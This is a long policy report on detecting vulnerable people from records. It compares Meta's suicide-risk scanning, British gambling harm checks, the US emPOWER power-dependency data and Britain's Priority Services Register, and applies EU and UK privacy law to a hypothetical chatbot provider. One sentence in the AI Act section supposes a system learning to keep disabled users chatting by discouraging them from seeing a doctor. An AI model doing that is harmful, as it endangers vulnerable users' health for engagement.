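No published study appears to show that Radar, Facebook's system or any similar scanning of social media reduced suicides or self-harm. Meta's best figure is that its software found more than 80% of the American accounts Meta referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. This suggests that the software found people whom other users had not yet reported, but not that those people were better off afterwards.

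Research on detection can't show whether responding to alerts helps people. Halsband and Heinrichs describe SAIPH, an independent system that uses public tweets to predict who will develop suicidal thoughts within ten days. Its developers checked it against regional suicide rates and the tweets of celebrities who had died by suicide. Those tests assess whether the software can recognise risk, but even if it can, the response to its alerts could do nothing or make things worse.

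The closest thing to evidence that such scanning helps comes from medicine. The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans patients' medical records for signs of suicide risk and offers those at high risk appointments and other services. Preliminary findings in 2018 showed fewer deaths from all causes among veterans in the programme than among those outside it. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the programme offered medical care from patients' existing provider, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of police visits arranged by a social network.

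National suicide rates would be a poor test of Facebook's system because it led to so few visits. Marks cites an estimate of 800,000 suicides a year worldwide. Even if each of the 3,500 visits had prevented one, the total would have fallen by less than half of 1%, and ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide a drop that small.

A better test would compare people whose posts scored just above the threshold for review with people whose posts scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that reviewers saw only the first group's posts, so a later difference in self-harm would probably be due to the review and what followed. Nobody would have to withhold help to run the test. But researchers would need to link Facebook accounts to hospital and death records, including for people the software had not flagged.

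## Gambling in Britain: operators required to watch for harm

Meta chose to scan posts for signs of suicide risk, but Britain's Gambling Commission requires online gambling companies to watch every customer for signs of harm and to step in when they find any. A company that fails to do so risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. The licence condition that creates this duty, *Remote customer interaction*, has mostly been in force since September 2022.

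### What operators have to watch

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account and must cover at least seven kinds of indicator. The examples in the middle column come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022). The last column gives the closest equivalent a chatbot provider could observe.

| Required indicator | Example in gambling | Closest chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
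| Spending | Spending far more than other customers | None, if users pay a flat fee or nothing |
| Patterns of spending | Large deposits on payday | None |
| Time spent | Longer sessions, gambling overnight | Longer sessions, late-night use |
| Behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting | Asking about the same worry over and over |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, or talk of the damage gambling is doing | Writing to support staff about harm |
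| Use of control tools | Changing deposit limits, taking repeated time-outs | Adding or removing a trusted contact |
| Account details | Failed deposits, several payment methods | Opening a new account after a ban |

Operators must also consider personal circumstances that make someone more vulnerable, such as poor health, bereavement or caring for a relative. The Commission expects them to act on what they already know, not to screen every customer for these circumstances. For example, if a customer mentions an illness to support staff, the operator should check the account for other signs of harm and monitor it closely.

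### From a pop-up to a closed account

The response has to match the number and strength of the signs. The Commission describes five levels:

1. Pop-ups or emails about the customer's spending, and temporary limits while staff make checks.
2. Phone calls, details of support services and less marketing.
3. Requiring the customer to set a spending limit, or hiding some products.
4. Stopping direct marketing and new bonuses, or imposing a limit or a break.
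5. Closing the account.

An operator can skip levels if the signs are serious. When the signs are strong, it must stop marketing and new bonuses, and its software must respond automatically, for example by blocking deposits. Each operator defines what counts as a strong sign.

The licence condition also requires a person to review automated action in every customer's case, but the guidance requires a full human review only if the customer contests the decision. The operator must tell customers about any automated decision that significantly affects them, but those who are too ashamed of their gambling to contest it may never get a full review.

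The Commission sets a minimum to stop operators from using thresholds so high that they find nobody. The share of customers an operator contacts each year must at least match the official rate of problem gambling for the products it sells. If an operator has 100,000 customers and the rate is 4%, it must contact at least 4,000 people. The Commission can use this minimum to identify operators that contact too few customers, but not those that choose them poorly. An operator that picked 4,000 customers at random would meet the minimum while reaching only about 160 of its 4,000 problem gamblers.

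### Two kinds of financial check

Operators must also look outside their own records for signs of money trouble. The Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check*, in force since August 2024, requires them to search public records for bankruptcies, court judgments over debt and similar orders. Financial risk assessments, which have not started, will use more sensitive data from credit reference agencies, the companies that keep records of people's debts for lenders. A customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) trigger both checks.

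| | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability check (now) | Over £150 in 30 days | Over £150 in 30 days |
| Risk assessment, first stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Risk assessment, final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The first evidence on vulnerability checks dates from when the threshold was still £500. Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, collected reports from operators that serve about 90% of British customers. On average, the operators checked 7% of active accounts in three months, and 78% of results came back within ten minutes. Most operators found the checks useful, but nobody measured whether customers suffered less harm.

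Some operators misunderstood the data from the checks, wrongly believing it was credit reference data. Others responded automatically to a single court judgment, which may concern a small or disputed bill. The Commission reminded them that they don't have to freeze an account because of one judgment.

The Commission tested risk assessments on past data between September 2024 and April 2025. The largest operators sent details of customers who had crossed the spending thresholds to three credit reference agencies. Helen Rhodes, the Commission's director of major policy projects, reports in *Financial risk assessments pilot* (2025) that the second of three stages included about 1.7 million assessments of 860,000 accounts. The agencies returned a result in 97% of the assessments without the customer having to do anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected.

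Fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment under the final thresholds. For a million accounts, that is fewer than 30,000 assessments, of which about 900 would require more from the customer, such as documents.

The 97% measures how often an agency could match a customer to a file, not how often the resulting assessment was correct. About 3% of the assessments found a file with little in it, and the Commission treats these customers as showing no financial risk. Someone who owes money only to friends would look equally safe. The agencies also gave differing results, and Rhodes's updates on the pilot include no false positive or false negative rate. Customers under 25 were harder to match than older ones, although the Commission gives them lower thresholds because it considers them more vulnerable.

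The pilot did find more financial trouble among high spenders. They were two to five times as likely as the agencies' comparison group to have defaulted on a debt in the past year, and two to four times as likely to have a debt management plan. These ratios don't show how common the trouble was. If 2% of the comparison group had defaulted, for example, only 4–10% of high spenders would have.

In July 2026, the Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments in stages. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that the first stage will cover only the largest operators and fewer than 0.5% of customers. An operator will receive an overall risk rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and debt management plans. During the early stages, the Commission won't punish an operator for failing to act on an assessment, as long as the operator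 meets its existing duties. The start date has not been set, but in November the Commission named the groups that will work out the details and said it would confirm the timetable at the end of the year, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*.

### What a chatbot provider could copy

The assessments use an ordinary signal, spending, to decide whose sensitive data anyone may look at. A chatbot provider could do the same with heavy use.

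Suppose the invented service had software search only the conversations of its heaviest 3% of users, or 300,000 people, for statements that illness keeps them at home. Suppose also that all 20,000 homebound, chronically ill users were in this group, that the other heavy users also averaged 40 conversations a week, and that the software had the same error rate as in the Clio example.

| Whose conversations the software searches | People flagged from the group | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
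|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,400 | 98,800 | 15% |
| Heaviest 3%, including the whole group | 17,400 | 11,000 | 61% |
| Heaviest 3%, including half the group | 8,700 | 11,400 | 43% |

Heavy use alone is a poor sign that someone is homebound, but it works well as a first filter and leaves the conversations of 97% of users unsearched. As the last row shows, the filter would miss homebound people who use the chatbot lightly, however vulnerable they were.

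### How well behaviour identifies problem gamblers

Researchers usually measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. To test whether an operator's records can identify problem gamblers, they need the records and questionnaire answers of the same people. Few studies have both. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* lists several earlier studies in which software predicted who would *self-exclude* (ask an operator to bar them), but only two in which it predicted self-reported problem gambling.

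Self-exclusion is convenient because operators already record it, but it is not the same as having a gambling problem. Some people exclude themselves as a precaution, and many with serious problems never do. Software trained on self-exclusion may therefore learn to find people who already recognise that they have a problem, and miss those who don't. Facebook's software, trained on reviewers' decisions, had a similar weakness.

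Behaviour reveals a good deal when gamblers describe it themselves. *Development of the Online Problem Gaming Behavior Index* tested 12 questions about how people gamble, not about the consequences. Scores correlated at 0.68 with the severity index, accounting for about 46% of its variation. A model that split the answers into three factors accounted for 51.7%, and adding details such as gender and type of gambling raised this only to 54%.

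This link is far stronger than the one between time on ChatGPT and social contact in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but probably in part because the same people answered two sets of similar questions. An operator's records don't depend on memory or honesty, but they cover only what a customer does with that operator. A correlation also doesn't show how many of the customers an operator flags would be problem gamblers.

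### Whether stepping in changes anything

The Commission advises operators that messages work better if they prompt customers to think about their gambling than if they seem to nag. It cites a 2015 study by Auer and Griffiths of pop-up messages on a real online slot machine as evidence that personal feedback makes messages more effective. But the guidance gives no figures for how much messages, limits or phone calls reduce gambling, and the Commission tells operators to test different messages themselves.

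Operators must evaluate their methods and be able to show the Commission the results, though the licence condition doesn't require them to publish anything. The Commission's main measure is whether signs of harm decrease after the operator acts. This measure can make a useless phone call look effective, because operators call people whose gambling is unusually heavy, some of whom would have cut back anyway. Others may switch to a competitor, which looks like recovery in the first operator's records.

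A randomised trial with questionnaires deals with both problems. *The Efficacy of Three Modalities of Internet-Based Psychotherapy* shows how to run one on a commercial site. The gambling site Winamax automatically emailed gamblers an invitation after they opened a session. The trial used the site's records of participants' gambling for the 30 days before they joined the trial, before week 6 and before week 12, along with the severity index at weeks 6 and 12. The researchers analysed the data independently of the company. Operators could test limits and phone calls in the same way, and a chatbot provider could randomise a change to its replies.

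### Objections and the regulator's answers

The risk assessments are intrusive, because a gambling company has no obvious business knowing about someone's unpaid debts. The Commission says that few customers will need one, that operators will never see bank accounts or other raw data, and that the assessments won't affect anyone's credit score. It also points out that some operators already ask customers for bank statements, a practice it calls "outdated, inconsistent and disproportionate" (Gambling Commission, 2026). That is a good argument for the assessments if operators stop asking for statements. The Commission says it will help operators avoid unnecessary requests, but for a high spender whom nobody would have asked for documents, the assessment is an extra intrusion.

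**Illegal sites.** Customers who dislike the checks may move to unlicensed sites that offer no protection. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, replies that risk assessments can't have driven anyone away so far, because no operator has acted on one. She also argues that replacing document requests with automatic checks should keep more people on licensed sites. Both sides are predicting, because the pilot didn't affect customers and so couldn't show how they would react.

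*Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* (Evans, 2026) reports that the industry criticised the Commission's decision as soon as it was announced. Some of the industry's complaints have merit, including the one about inconsistent data. But operators also have a financial reason to object, because high spenders bring in a large share of their revenue and the Commission expects them to lose some of that revenue, mostly from customers in financial difficulty.

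The same records identify customers who are in trouble and customers who are worth marketing to, because someone who deposits often, plays for hours and chases losses is both. The Commission therefore forbids any commercial use of risk assessment data and bans direct marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm.

A former problem gambler, known as RTM, sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over events between 2017 and 2019. He argued that they had profiled him extensively and sent him direct marketing without his consent, and that this had fuelled his gambling. In January 2025 the High Court agreed that his consent was not valid (Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025)). The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026, holding that consent depends on what a person did and communicated, not on their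 state of mind (CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling*). Even a company's knowledge that its customer is a problem gambler is irrelevant to whether he consented, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case*. The case is going back to the High Court (SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026)).

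The case concerned profiling for marketing, and the rulings don't establish that the company reused data it had collected to protect people. They suggest that the right to refuse consent is weak protection for vulnerable customers, who may well click "accept". A ban on marketing to these customers applies whatever they click.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A gambling operator's records show exactly how much each customer has lost with it, while a chatbot provider has no comparable record of harm. These losses are a large part of the harm from gambling, although a rich customer may not miss the money.

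Gambling disorder is also a recognised diagnosis, and researchers in several countries use the same severity index, though some prefer a cutoff score of 5 to the usual 8. Chatbot researchers have no common scale for harm, so there is no official rate of it, and a regulator couldn't require providers to contact a minimum share of their users.

Restricting use is also less risky for gamblers than for chatbot users. Someone in financial trouble is nearly always better off gambling less, and a customer limited by mistake loses some entertainment. The Commission suggests closing the accounts of customers whose brain injury or medication makes them take more risks. Closing a homebound chatbot user's account could leave that person without help.

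## Registers of people who depend on electrical equipment at home

Someone who uses a ventilator at home needs help to arrive during a power cut before the battery runs out, whereas gambling companies protect customers mainly by limiting what they can do. Two public schemes try to find people who depend on such equipment before the power fails. The American scheme, emPOWER, identifies them from their medical bills without asking them, while Britain's Priority Services Register relies mainly on people coming forward.

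### Finding people through insurance claims

emPOWER belongs to the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS. It uses claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. HHS estimates that more than 3 million people on Medicare rely on electrical equipment to live independently at home, and that a long power cut can endanger their lives within hours or days.

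The idea came from watching disaster responses go wrong. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. mines personal health data to find those at risk in emergencies*, a reprint of a 2014 New York Times article, describes how the federal health official Nicole Lurie saw an ambulance take a woman to hospital after a 2011 tornado in Alabama only because she had run out of oxygen. Someone could have brought her a tank instead. After Hurricane Sandy, emergency teams in New York had to knock on every door in darkened tower blocks because officials didn't know who needed help.

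emPOWER counts a person if Medicare has a recent enough claim for certain equipment. HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography* gives the time limits: 13 months for most devices, including ventilators and home dialysis machines, 36 months for oxygen concentrators, and five years for implanted heart pumps. A long limit catches people whose equipment rarely generates a new bill, but it probably also includes some who have stopped using it.

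A Medicare claim is still much better evidence than a chatbot conversation, because asking about an oxygen concentrator doesn't generate a bill for one.

### Three levels of access

HHS releases the data at three levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | Who can get it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public map | Number of people in each state, county and ZIP code (postal area) | Anyone | Updated monthly |
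| Planning dataset | Numbers by type of equipment and care | Public health authorities | Monthly |
| Outreach dataset | Names, addresses and devices | Authorised state and territorial health authorities | On request, in an emergency |

The first two levels are aggregate monitoring. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Hurricane Responders Track People Whose Lives Depend on Power* (2017), electricity companies have used emPOWER to decide where to restore power first, and hospitals have used it to estimate how many people will need transport and care. Neither the companies nor the hospitals need people's names for these purposes.

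Small counts could identify people, so HHS shows any count from 1 to 10 as 11. It must also keep people from working out a hidden count by subtraction. Suppose a county has three ZIP codes with 120, 85 and 3 people. If HHS published the true total of 208, anyone could subtract the two larger counts and get 3. If it instead added the displayed counts, the total would be 216, and subtraction would give only 11. HHS's *Optional De Identified Dataset Job Aid* has a similar example, whose total of 426 is exact only if every cell marked 11 contains 11 people.

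Clio discards groups that are too small, whereas emPOWER masks small counts in a way that still lets planners see that somebody is there. This is useful in thinly populated areas, but the errors add up. If 40 ZIP codes had two people each, and each was displayed as 11, a planner would get a total of 440 instead of 80. Overcounting is still safer than undercounting, because it leads planners to send too many generators rather than too few.

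Masking lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. If counts above 11 are exact, someone who sees a ZIP code's count rise from 14 to 15 in the month a neighbour comes home from hospital might infer that the neighbour now uses such equipment. HHS says it tests the planning data for new risks every month, and users of the public map agree not to try to identify people.

The public map can't guide a rescue, as Route Fifty's *HHS launches mapping tool to protect at-risk Medicare patients* (2015) pointed out when the map launched. Rescuers need the third level of data, which contains names and addresses. To get it, a health authority must submit a request during an incident, emergency or disaster. HHS reviews the request and releases only the minimum data necessary. In Clio's safety runs, by contrast, the company that analyses the conversations also decides when to trace them to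 accounts.

### The New Orleans test

HHS first tested the named list in New Orleans in June 2013, using a simulated hurricane. It gave local officials the names and addresses of 611 people who appeared to use oxygen equipment or ventilators. The next day, teams of emergency workers, health officials and volunteers set out to visit roughly 200 of the homes.

*Using medicare data to identify individuals who are electricity dependent* (DeSalvo, Lurie and colleagues, 2014) reported that the claims were 93% accurate in identifying people who used an oxygen concentrator or ventilator at home. The evaluation was not independent, because Karen DeSalvo was the city's health commissioner and Lurie helped create the programme, but a visitor can easily check whether a house contains an oxygen machine.

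The teams visited only people on the list, so the 93% is in effect a positive predictive value and doesn't measure how many people the list missed. One person it missed was René Brunét, a 92-year-old cinema owner who used a ventilator and whose type of Medicare plan was not in the data. He later told a reporter how frightened he was when a power failure left him without oxygen.

The data now cover people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but not people who have only other kinds of insurance. In 2017, DeSalvo urged Congress to pay for adding private insurance and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. *Leveraging Medicaid Claims to Map Complex Chronic Conditions for Emergency Preparedness* (2025) describes the system Florida has since built from its own Medicaid claims.

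During the visits, more than half of those asked said they would need help in a hurricane, and in one neighbourhood nobody with an electric breathing device had a spare battery. Yet only 15 of the 611 people had joined the city's own register for residents who need help in an emergency.

Nearly everyone let the visitors in, and the official who led one team said most people were grateful. But the teams told people how they had been found only if they asked, so letting a team in didn't amount to approving the use of medical bills. HHS had described the data sharing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and an HHS lawyer said this put everyone on Medicare on notice "at least theoretically".

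Officials briefed roughly a dozen disability advocates, who were generally supportive, but Christy Dunaway, who worked on emergency planning for a national disability organisation, called the use of the data invasive. She and others worried that officials might force people into shelters unsuited to disabled people, or that people would count on a rescue that never came.

Federal officials also decided, at least at first, not to use the data to find people in "stigmatized groups", such as those with mental illnesses or intellectual disabilities. A chatbot provider that followed the same rule could not list users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, the people OpenAI uses classifiers to look for.

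### What happened in real disasters

Health authorities have since used the named lists in many emergencies. HHS's *emPOWER in Action* gives these examples:

- After Hurricanes Irma and Maria, officials located and evacuated 235 dialysis patients from two islands in the US Virgin Islands.
- During Hurricane Matthew, Florida made automated calls to more than 40,000 people in the storm's path.
- During a wildfire in Tennessee, the National Guard contacted more than 70 people who depended on oxygen, and one was evacuated for medical care.
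- During wildfires in Los Angeles County, officials contacted 38 equipment and oxygen suppliers, which could pass information on to about 600 patients.

The evacuation is the most convincing case, because people with kidney failure can't survive long without dialysis, but nobody reports how many of the 235 would have reached treatment without the list. The automated calls are weaker evidence, since the figure doesn't show how many people answered or did anything differently. HHS chose all these examples to promote its own programme. Like Facebook's counts of police visits, they are a better measure of how much was done than of how much it helped.

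The Los Angeles example shows that an authority can sometimes help people without contacting them itself. The suppliers already knew their customers, so a call from a supplier was probably less alarming than one from the government.

### Britain's Priority Services Register

People usually join the Priority Services Register by contacting their energy supplier, the company that runs their local network, or their water company. Joining is free, and each company keeps its own register.

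The National Audit Office's *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026) explains that 30 "needs codes" make someone eligible to register. The codes cover people who rely on medical equipment, but also many others, including those with health conditions or young children. Cancer Care Map's *Priority Services Register* says that people of state pension age can join the energy registers whether or not they are ill.

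Companies must provide people on the register with services such as bills and messages in accessible formats, meter readings for those who can't do their own, and an alternative water supply if the mains fail. Customers can also name someone to deal with the company for them. In an emergency, energy customers may get hot meals, according to Big Issue. Companies must contact everyone on the register every two years to check their details.

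Uptake has grown a lot but remains well below the estimated number of eligible people.

| | Households on the register, 2024–25 | Households estimated to be eligible | Share of eligible households registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | about 34% | about 74% | about 46% |
| Water | 13% | 52% | 25% |

The energy regulator, Ofgem, estimates that another 40% of households might be eligible but have not signed up, which gives the 74% in the table. Many people have never heard of the register, which is one reason for the shortfall. Ofgem's chief executive has said that only one in three consumers know about it.

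If three-quarters of households are eligible, however, a register that included them all would be little help to a company deciding where to send its one spare generator. The company needs to know whose ventilator is about to stop. Ofgem has noted that the broad criteria could dilute the register's main purpose of keeping people safe.

The codes also record people's characteristics more than their needs. During a power cut, a deaf customer may need a text message and a blind customer a phone call. The National Audit Office warns that companies may lack the details to provide the right help.

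Sharing data between companies is difficult too. A customer who switches energy supplier or moves to another network's area has to register again. In a pilot led by Northumbrian Water, companies compared data on 1.3 million registered customers. They found 350,000 people, more than a quarter, who were missing from at least one company's register, and 110,000 whose needs the companies had recorded inconsistently. In May 2024, the government promised a combined register that people would have to join only once, but progress has been limited. No single public body is responsible for the present system.

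Satisfaction is five percentage points higher among energy customers on the register than among other customers. This could be because of the services, or because people who manage to register differ from those who don't. Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether the register keeps anyone safe in a power cut.

### Whom each method misses

The New Orleans test is the clearest evidence for inferring need from records. The city's own register listed only 15 of the 611 people (2.5%). Registers run by electricity companies may be more complete. In *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, 40% of respondents who lived with someone dependent on electrical medical equipment said that person had registered with a utility, but that was only 25 respondents.

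Isolated people are probably the least likely to register, because they have fewer people to tell them about the register or help them apply. Disability Scoop's *Hurricane Season Has Individuals With Disabilities On Edge* describes residents of one New Orleans apartment building who had never heard of the city's register. But none of these sources measures isolation directly, and some homebound people have relatives or carers who can register them.

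Registration has advantages that better software can't replace. People know they are on the list, can leave out facts they want to keep private, and may mention needs that don't appear in medical bills. Joining can also count as consent, though whether consent is necessary is a separate question. But a register can create a false sense of security. *When the Power Fails* (2021), from the association of American state health officials (ASTHO), reports advocates' concern that people who expect the government to rescue them may not make their own plans.

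Officials can also combine the two methods without sharing names. If the public map shows 300 people who depend on electrical equipment in a ZIP code and the city's register lists five, officials know to advertise the register there or send someone to explain it.

### Two possible designs for a chatbot provider

Neither scheme was designed for chatbots, so the designs below are only a hypothetical extension of them to the invented service.

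The provider could follow emPOWER by having software look for users who say illness keeps them at home. Analysts would see only counts by region or topic, with small numbers masked. A separate organisation would hold the key that links the counts to accounts and release names only in an emergency defined in advance.

The main weakness of this design is its low accuracy. In New Orleans, 93% of the people on the list used the equipment. The invented service flagged about 116,000 users, and only 15% of those flags were correct. The map would also be poor at showing where homebound users are concentrated. If the flags were spread evenly over 1,000 areas, each area would have about 116, of which 17 would be correct. An area with twice the usual number of homebound users would have about 134, only 15% more.

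The provider could offer a setting, modelled on the Priority Services Register, where users state their circumstances and choose what should change. A user might write that she can't easily leave home and ask the chatbot to suggest phone or video appointments before suggesting clinic visits. She might also want extra checks on answers about medicines, or early notice when the provider plans to withdraw a model she relies on. Recording these requests would be more useful than recording a label such as "disabled", and she could delete them at any time.

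Many eligible people would never find the setting. The table applies the sign-up rates of the existing registers to the invented service's 20,000 homebound, chronically ill users.

| Sign-up rate copied from | Share who join | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans city register | 2.5% | about 490 |
| British water registers | 25% | 5,000 |
| British energy registers | 46% | about 9,200 |

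The provider could raise these numbers by having the chatbot mention the setting whenever someone writes about being housebound. The provider would not have to store anything about people who ignored the suggestion. A mistaken suggestion would do little harm, because most people could ignore one irrelevant sentence.

Both designs are harder to justify than the public schemes. An emPOWER list goes to a health authority that has a legal duty to protect people and can send a nurse or a fire crew. A chatbot provider would have to make an arrangement with such an authority or decide for itself what to do with the names.

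A power cut also has a location, a beginning and an end, so officials know when they need the list and when they no longer do. Being ill and alone at home may last for years, and if that counted as an emergency, the list would always be accessible. The closest equivalent to a power cut might be an outage of the chatbot or the withdrawal of a model that people depend on, but the provider could warn all its users about either without knowing who was homebound.

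Finally, rescuers know to bring oxygen to a person who has run out of it. No comparable remedy exists for someone who relies on a chatbot because nobody else is there, so a provider that found all 20,000 of these users would still have to work out how to help them.

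## What the law allows in the EU, Britain and the United States

emPOWER uses a government's own insurance records, and British utilities keep the Priority Services Register under their regulators' rules. A chatbot provider that wants to find ill or isolated users has no comparable mandate, so it has to look for permission in general privacy law. In the EU, Britain and Washington State, that law can treat even an inference that someone is ill as health data, and a wish to help doesn't change this.

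### When an inference counts as health data

The EU's main privacy law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health. Labelling an account "homebound and chronically ill" is therefore profiling, whatever the label is for.

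The GDPR allows profiling if the company has a *lawful basis* from a fixed list, such as consent, a legal obligation or the company's legitimate interests. To process "special categories" of data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, the company also needs an exception to Article 9, which otherwise forbids it.

In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that data can belong to a special category even if someone has to infer the sensitive fact from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, were published online. Because a partner's name can indicate a person's sexual orientation, the court held that publishing it counted as processing special category data.

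The formal ruling covers only sexual orientation. However, the Court rejected the idea that health data need a more direct link because Article 9 refers to data "concerning" health but data "revealing" political opinions. It did so partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal a person's health status. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, reads the ruling as covering any personal data that may indirectly reveal someone's health. That is a commentator's reading, though it follows the Court's reasoning closely. Taken literally, it could cover a request for low-sugar recipes. The exact boundary matters less to a provider that deliberately searches for ill people, because it explicitly labels users as ill.

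A second ruling, in July 2023, concerned Facebook's practice of combining users' data from other websites and apps. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the ban applies whether the sensitive information concerns the user or another person. A daughter's question about her father's dialysis can therefore contain health data about him. The Court also said the ban applies even if the information is wrong. In the invented service, the 98,800 people wrongly listed as homebound would have the same protection as the 17,400 listed correctly.

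### Which exceptions could cover protection

The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's *vital interests*, but in the Facebook case the CJEU held that a commercial social network can't use this basis "in a purely abstract and preventive manner". The same reasoning would probably apply to a commercial chatbot that scanned everyone in case someone needed help. For health data, Article 9 also requires that the person be physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a homebound man who is typing messages can usually consent.

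In *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing interprets the vital-interests basis for processing personal data as covering individual emergencies. He thinks the danger must be concrete, though not necessarily immediately fatal, and that a company generally can't use this basis to override a capable person's refusal. His reading wouldn't support a permanent list of vulnerable users.

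A provider would probably struggle to rely on the public interest instead. The Court thought it unlikely that a company like Meta had been entrusted with a public task such as "research for social good". Article 9 has a separate exception for substantial public interest, but it must be based on EU or national law, and no general EU law requires chatbot providers to identify homebound users. An obligation under American law doesn't count either, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis only if it comes from the EU or a member state.

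This leaves explicit consent as the clearest route. The user must be able to refuse without losing the service, which is especially important for someone who has nobody else to ask. Christakis recommends separate controls for safety, analytics and training, so that a user could accept crisis support but refuse a search for signs of illness.

Article 9 also has an exception for research and statistics, which again must be based on EU or national law and subject to safeguards. This exception is better suited to counting the users in a high-risk group than to listing them, because the GDPR's preamble says that statistical results should not be used to support decisions about particular people.

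A provider that relies on an exception still needs a lawful basis. If that basis is its legitimate interests, it must tell users what the interest is, process only the data strictly necessary for it and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. A measure isn't necessary if a less intrusive one would work just as well. If the provider can protect homebound users by correcting its answers about drug interactions for everyone, it will struggle to justify a list of those users.

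Lithuania's ethics commission argued that it had too few staff to check all the declarations itself. The Court replied that a public authority's lack of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights. It would probably be little more sympathetic to a company that scanned every account because answering complaints would cost too much.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, including by profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The restrictions are stricter when the decision uses health data. Explicit consent can permit such decisions if there are safeguards. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any large-scale processing of health data, so a provider would need one before searching millions of accounts, even if it planned to publish only a total.

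### When a count stops being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Data with names replaced by internal codes is still personal data if someone can link the codes back to people. In OpenAI's study with MIT, the software attached labels to users' internal identifiers, so those labels would count as personal data in the company's hands.

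A statement that about 20,000 of the invented service's 10 million users are homebound and chronically ill identifies nobody, but a table showing one such user in a named village might identify that person. The test doesn't set a minimum group size or mention epsilon, but aggregation thresholds and differential privacy can both help a provider show that identification is unlikely.

Reporting only anonymous totals reduces the legal problem but doesn't remove it. To produce those totals, software has to process identifiable people's conversations and classify some of them as ill, and the GDPR covers that step even if no employee sees a message.

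Some of these rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows the proposed changes marked up on the existing text.

### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

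An extra check on answers about medicines would fall outside the ban, because it exploits nobody and makes harm less likely. But the law covers effects as well as aims, so a provider could break it without meaning to. This could happen if the provider identified disabled users in order to support them, and its software then learned to keep them chatting by discouraging them from seeing a doctor.

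The law is less clear about isolation than about disability. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness in itself from "social situation" because anyone may experience it, although a separate ban on manipulative techniques may still apply. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the courts have the final say.

A system that falls outside the AI Act's ban must still comply with the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it would publish joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the two laws interact.

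### Britain's new safeguarding ground

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since made it easier for organisations to use personal data to protect vulnerable people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a lawful basis called *recognised legitimate interest*, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). It covers a short list of approved purposes, including safeguarding, and an organisation that uses it doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the interests of the person whose data it uses.

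The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in its guidance, *Safeguarding condition*, that this can include protecting a group whose members share serious health conditions or care needs. That sounds very close to the invented service's homebound group. However, an adult counts as vulnerable only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect three things:

- The person needs care and support.
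- The person is experiencing neglect or harm, or is at risk of it.
- Because of those needs, the person can't protect themselves.

Many homebound people would meet the first condition, needing care, but not the third, being unable to protect themselves. Rich Kaplan, who used ChatGPT to win an appeal against his insurer, was seriously ill but very able to look after his own interests. The evidence may also be too weak. If only 15% of people on a list are homebound, being on it is hardly reasonable cause to suspect that someone needs care, let alone that they can't protect themselves.

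The new ground also provides only a lawful basis. In *When can we use recognised legitimate interest?*, the ICO says that health data still need a separate Article 9 condition. The most likely one is the safeguarding condition in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which has a similar test for adults at risk. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the organisation can act without consent only if the person can't give it, the organisation can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or asking for it would undermine the protection. The organisation generally needs a written policy as well.

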